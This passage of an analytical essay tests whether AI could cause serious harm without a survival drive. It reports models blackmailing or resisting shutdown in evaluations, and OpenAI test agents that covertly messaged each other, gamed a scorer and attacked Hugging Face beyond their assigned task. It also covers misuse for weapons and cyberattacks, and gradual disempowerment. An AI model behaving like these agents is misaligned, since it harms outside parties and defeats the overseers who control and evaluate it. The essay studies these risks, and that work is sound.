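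The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected more fundamentally that a system can care about its survival only if, like a living body, it has to keep rebuilding itself and could fail. In his view, a chatbot has nothing to care about, because what it writes doesn't affect whether it continues to exist. He suggests that a machine that did care would serve people poorly, because it would sometimes put off a job to protect itself.

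Di Paolo may be right that "will" is the wrong word for Harari to use. If so, none of the models in these tests has a survival drive in the full sense, and Pinker and LeCun are right about what current AI lacks. But M3 covers behaviour as well as drives. Mitchell herself warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

### How good is the evidence?

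Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticise this whole field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when hopeful scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They say that studies of AI "scheming" often lack a clear hypothesis and a control condition, meaning a comparison case in which the suspected cause is absent. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Some of the better tests do include controls, such as Google DeepMind's shutdown after the task was finished and Migliarini and colleagues' outside judges.

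*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure, how much of it they covered, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. None scored well on the last criterion. The review rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the behaviour. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, and newer models could be more or less prone to self-preservation.

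Better evidence may be hard to get. A fully realistic test would have to let a model believe it could escape or do harm, and a responsible researcher would hesitate to make that possible. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but it doesn't seem to have been aimed at the agents' survival.

### The newest models

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation (The Next Web, 2026). According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The zeros from Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence of a general improvement, because those models never had that training.

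How the researchers taught good behaviour also mattered. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical problems had the same effect, even though the conversations hardly resembled the tests.

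Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models, known as system cards, make broader claims about alignment as a whole. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, from June, takes risky actions on its own initiative less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but is less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". These are a developer's judgments of its own products.

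The improvement supports LeCun's confidence that engineers can correct a machine's objectives when problems appear. It doesn't support M3, because Anthropic had to work out why its models resorted to blackmail and then train the tendency out of them. M3 implies that the models shouldn't have had this tendency to begin with.

### What would reveal a survival drive?

The tests show that self-preserving behaviour can occur in systems that natural selection didn't produce, and without anyone designing it in. A defender could reply that natural selection was involved, because the models learned the behaviour from people who evolved. But defending M3 this way would require giving up M2, the premise that natural selection doesn't shape AI systems.

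Whether any model has a stable drive to survive is a separate question, and the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Task unfinished, clear order to allow shutdown | Task finished, ordinary setting | Task finished, dramatic setting | Change in training that should reduce resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Complies | Complies | Complies | None needed |
| Rewards for finishing tasks | May resist | Complies | Complies | Scoring a stop as highly as a finish |
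| Roles learned from writing | Complies unless the setting is dramatic | Complies | May resist | Different stories about AI |
| Survival drive | Resists | Resists | Resists | Neither of these alone |

The third column matters most. Suppose a model had finished its work, had been clearly told to accept shutdown, and was in a dull setting that it didn't recognise as a test. If it still resisted, and did so across many unrelated situations even when this hurt its other goals, a survival drive would be the best explanation. Google DeepMind's test of shutdown after the maths problems came closest to these conditions, and all three models complied in every run.

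## Can AI cause serious harm without any drive to survive?

Suppose the motive claim is right that no AI system has a drive to survive or dominate, and suppose the self-preserving behaviour that researchers saw in tests disappears for good. The conclusion that AI cannot pose serious risk still depends on the premise that serious harm requires such a drive (M4). Most versions of the argument leave this premise unstated.

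M4 is false of technology in general. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in central China burst after a typhoon, and the flood killed tens of thousands of people, though a dam has no drive to survive. A defender of M4 could reply that AI worries people because, unlike a dam, it acts, but acting requires only a goal. Pinker and LeCun agree that machines can have goals, which people will supply. For M4 to hold, those goals and the ways machines pursue them would have to be harmless, and the lack of a survival drive doesn't guarantee either.

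LeCun and Zador rule out only an accidental takeover, so they don't hold M4 themselves. In their Scientific American essay, they call weapons, economic disruption, failures in life-critical applications and the "unknown unknowns" of any new technology all "more concerning than an inadvertent robot takeover". Even in their worst case, a world war between robot armies, they expect the robots to "remain under our command". Humans would then be to blame, but the robots could kill as many people as if they had rebelled.

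The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects of wide adoption on jobs and people's ability to make their own choices. Of these eight risks, only loss of control resembles the takeover that the motive claim is meant to rule out.

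### People who use AI to do harm

A person who uses AI as a weapon supplies the motive. A machine with no will of its own may even suit an aggressor better than human accomplices, who can lose their nerve, go to the police or refuse to fire on a crowd.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and had it propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The researchers only had to change the system's target, and it produced these designs without any drive to survive. Someone would still have to make the weapons, and it is harder to find out how much AI helps with that practical work.

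The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience each worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The rest could use only the internet.

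Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This is only partly reassuring, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no effect. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the people with AI completed the step than of those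 without it.

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also suggest that novices may not recognise a model's mistakes, whereas people with training can check its advice and use the good parts. We can therefore learn little from the trial about how much AI would help a malicious biologist.

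According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so a model's knowledge can lead to damage more directly. The same report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use similar agents to find and repair flaws first, and nobody knows which side will gain more. Those findings date from before December 2025. By July 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company without anyone asking them to, and a person who wanted such a break-in could presumably have directed similar agents to carry it out.

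### The attack on Hugging Face

A machine can also do harm while carrying out an assigned task, much as fishers on the Yangtze destroyed the baiji while trying to catch other animals. This can happen through two faults, neither of which involves a wish to survive. Sometimes people give the machine a goal that poorly represents what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. Sometimes the machine learns the wrong goal from good examples, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

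The most serious recent case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to break into software. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses in practice targets, and an automated scorer would judge the results. Some tasks were impossible because the test included weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

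The agents seem to have attacked to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

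The attack doesn't require a survival drive. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents described this as "sacrificing" themselves. That is a strong word for failing a test, and it isn't evidence that an agent would accept being shut down, but an individual drive to survive would still be an odd explanation for the attack.

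A defender of the argument could object that breaking into a company to get information is a way of seeking power, so these agents did behave as though they had a drive to dominate. If so, M4 still holds, because it covers only systems that don't behave this way. But M3 is false, since neither natural selection nor deliberate design made the agents behave like this. The argument needs both premises, and the attack contradicts one of them whichever way we describe it.

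The cause is less certain than the events. The goal of getting a high score looks misspecified, and training that rewarded high scores may have encouraged the agents to pursue them by any available means. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. In The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says this AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

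People also disagree about how close this came to something worse. The agents exposed some of OpenAI's internal data and broke into another company, harm far short of mass casualties. But Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged, on evidence from 2025, that agents couldn't yet sustain the long autonomous operations that loss of control would probably require. This attack was coordinated and lasted several days, so that judgement now looks out of date, at least for computer networks.

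### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. This third route doesn't require a machine to break any rule.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These systems' dependence on human work also creates an incentive to look after people, even when nobody demands it. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, needs its citizens healthy enough to earn them. If AI does most of the work, that incentive disappears. Voting and buying may then have less influence too, as money and decisions move away from ordinary people.

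Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. At that share, workers in an economy with an output of 100 receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 while the share going to wages falls to 10%, they receive 100. They are better off, but businesses have less reason to make what they want, because their share of the economy's income is a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a harsher version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

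In the example, the other 900 still goes to somebody, at first the people who own the machines. This looks like extreme inequality rather than a loss of human control. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners would also have to hand over their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them into it, because a firm that checks everything its AI does will be slower than one that doesn't. No one has to want people to lose control, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional.

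Boudry objects that almost all stories of AI domination tacitly assume machines with unified goals or drives like ours. His objection applies to many takeover stories, but not to this one, which involves no such machine.

A better objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that would slow it. People act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to make them irrelevant could likewise organise, vote or strike long before it does. Jedlička therefore thinks the gradual scenario is unlikely to unfold as described.

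Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but reply that companies profiting from AI will spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the companies would win. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he expects fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

There is little evidence so far to settle the matter, so this route relies more on argument than the other two do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect of AI on overall employment by late 2025, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some exposed occupations, such as writing. These findings are consistent with an early stage of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but equally consistent with an ordinary change in the labour market.

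### Are these problems that institutions can manage?

Defenders can accept all of this and still think the motive claim matters. Societies have long experience with dangerous tools, careless operators and lost jobs. They license explosives, inspect aircraft and pay unemployment benefits. People are most alarmed by the prospect of a clever AI that plans against them, and an AI without a hostile motive would not do that.

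Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a similar case, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Since we have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, the argument goes, we needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing these failings would reduce many serious risks, but point out that if every bad decision counts as human frailty, the argument applies to any technology and gives no guidance about AI in particular. Finding out which failings matter most would require studying the disasters that its proponents would set aside.

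Defenders also point to the many stages at which people could intervene. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Others note that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and that its operators can turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such measures would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could manipulate people or get its supplies elsewhere. This objection is much weaker if the motive claim is true, because a machine that never resists shutdown leaves its off switch working, however intelligent it is. This is probably the motive claim's most valuable implication.

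A working off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to use it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. (Swoboda and colleagues add that he has since become worried about misuse.) According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody had realised what they were doing. Even if people notice, they may hesitate. A hospital or bank that has replaced most of its staff with AI can't easily switch it off, even if the AI wouldn't resist.

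The institutions are at an early stage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what AI systems are permitted to do. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that companies in the United States still report such incidents voluntarily. Boudry and Friederich are encouraged by the safety record of airlines, but airlines don't decide how long investigators may spend at a crash site, whereas OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation into its own agents.

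Governments can pass laws, and a few have started to, so these gaps don't show that institutions will fail. The assessment also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover readiness for the robot war that LeCun and Zador describe as the worst case.

We can use the categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to separate the risks that are lower if the defenders' reply is right from those that are unchanged.

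| Category | Risk | What changes if AI has no drive to survive or dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Almost nothing, because people supply the motive |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | Nothing, because errors need no motive |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | The risk falls, because one reason to resist people is gone |
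| Systemic risks | Lost jobs | Nothing, because employers decide whom to replace |
| Systemic risks | Weaker human autonomy | Little, because people choose to rely on AI |

The report lists three requirements for losing control of AI: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The motive claim concerns only the tendency, which could also come from a person's order to evade control or from a badly specified task. If the tendency comes mostly from something like a survival drive, removing that drive would remove most of the danger, but most of it would remain if the tendency comes mostly from the pursuit of assigned tasks, as it seems to have done in July 2026.
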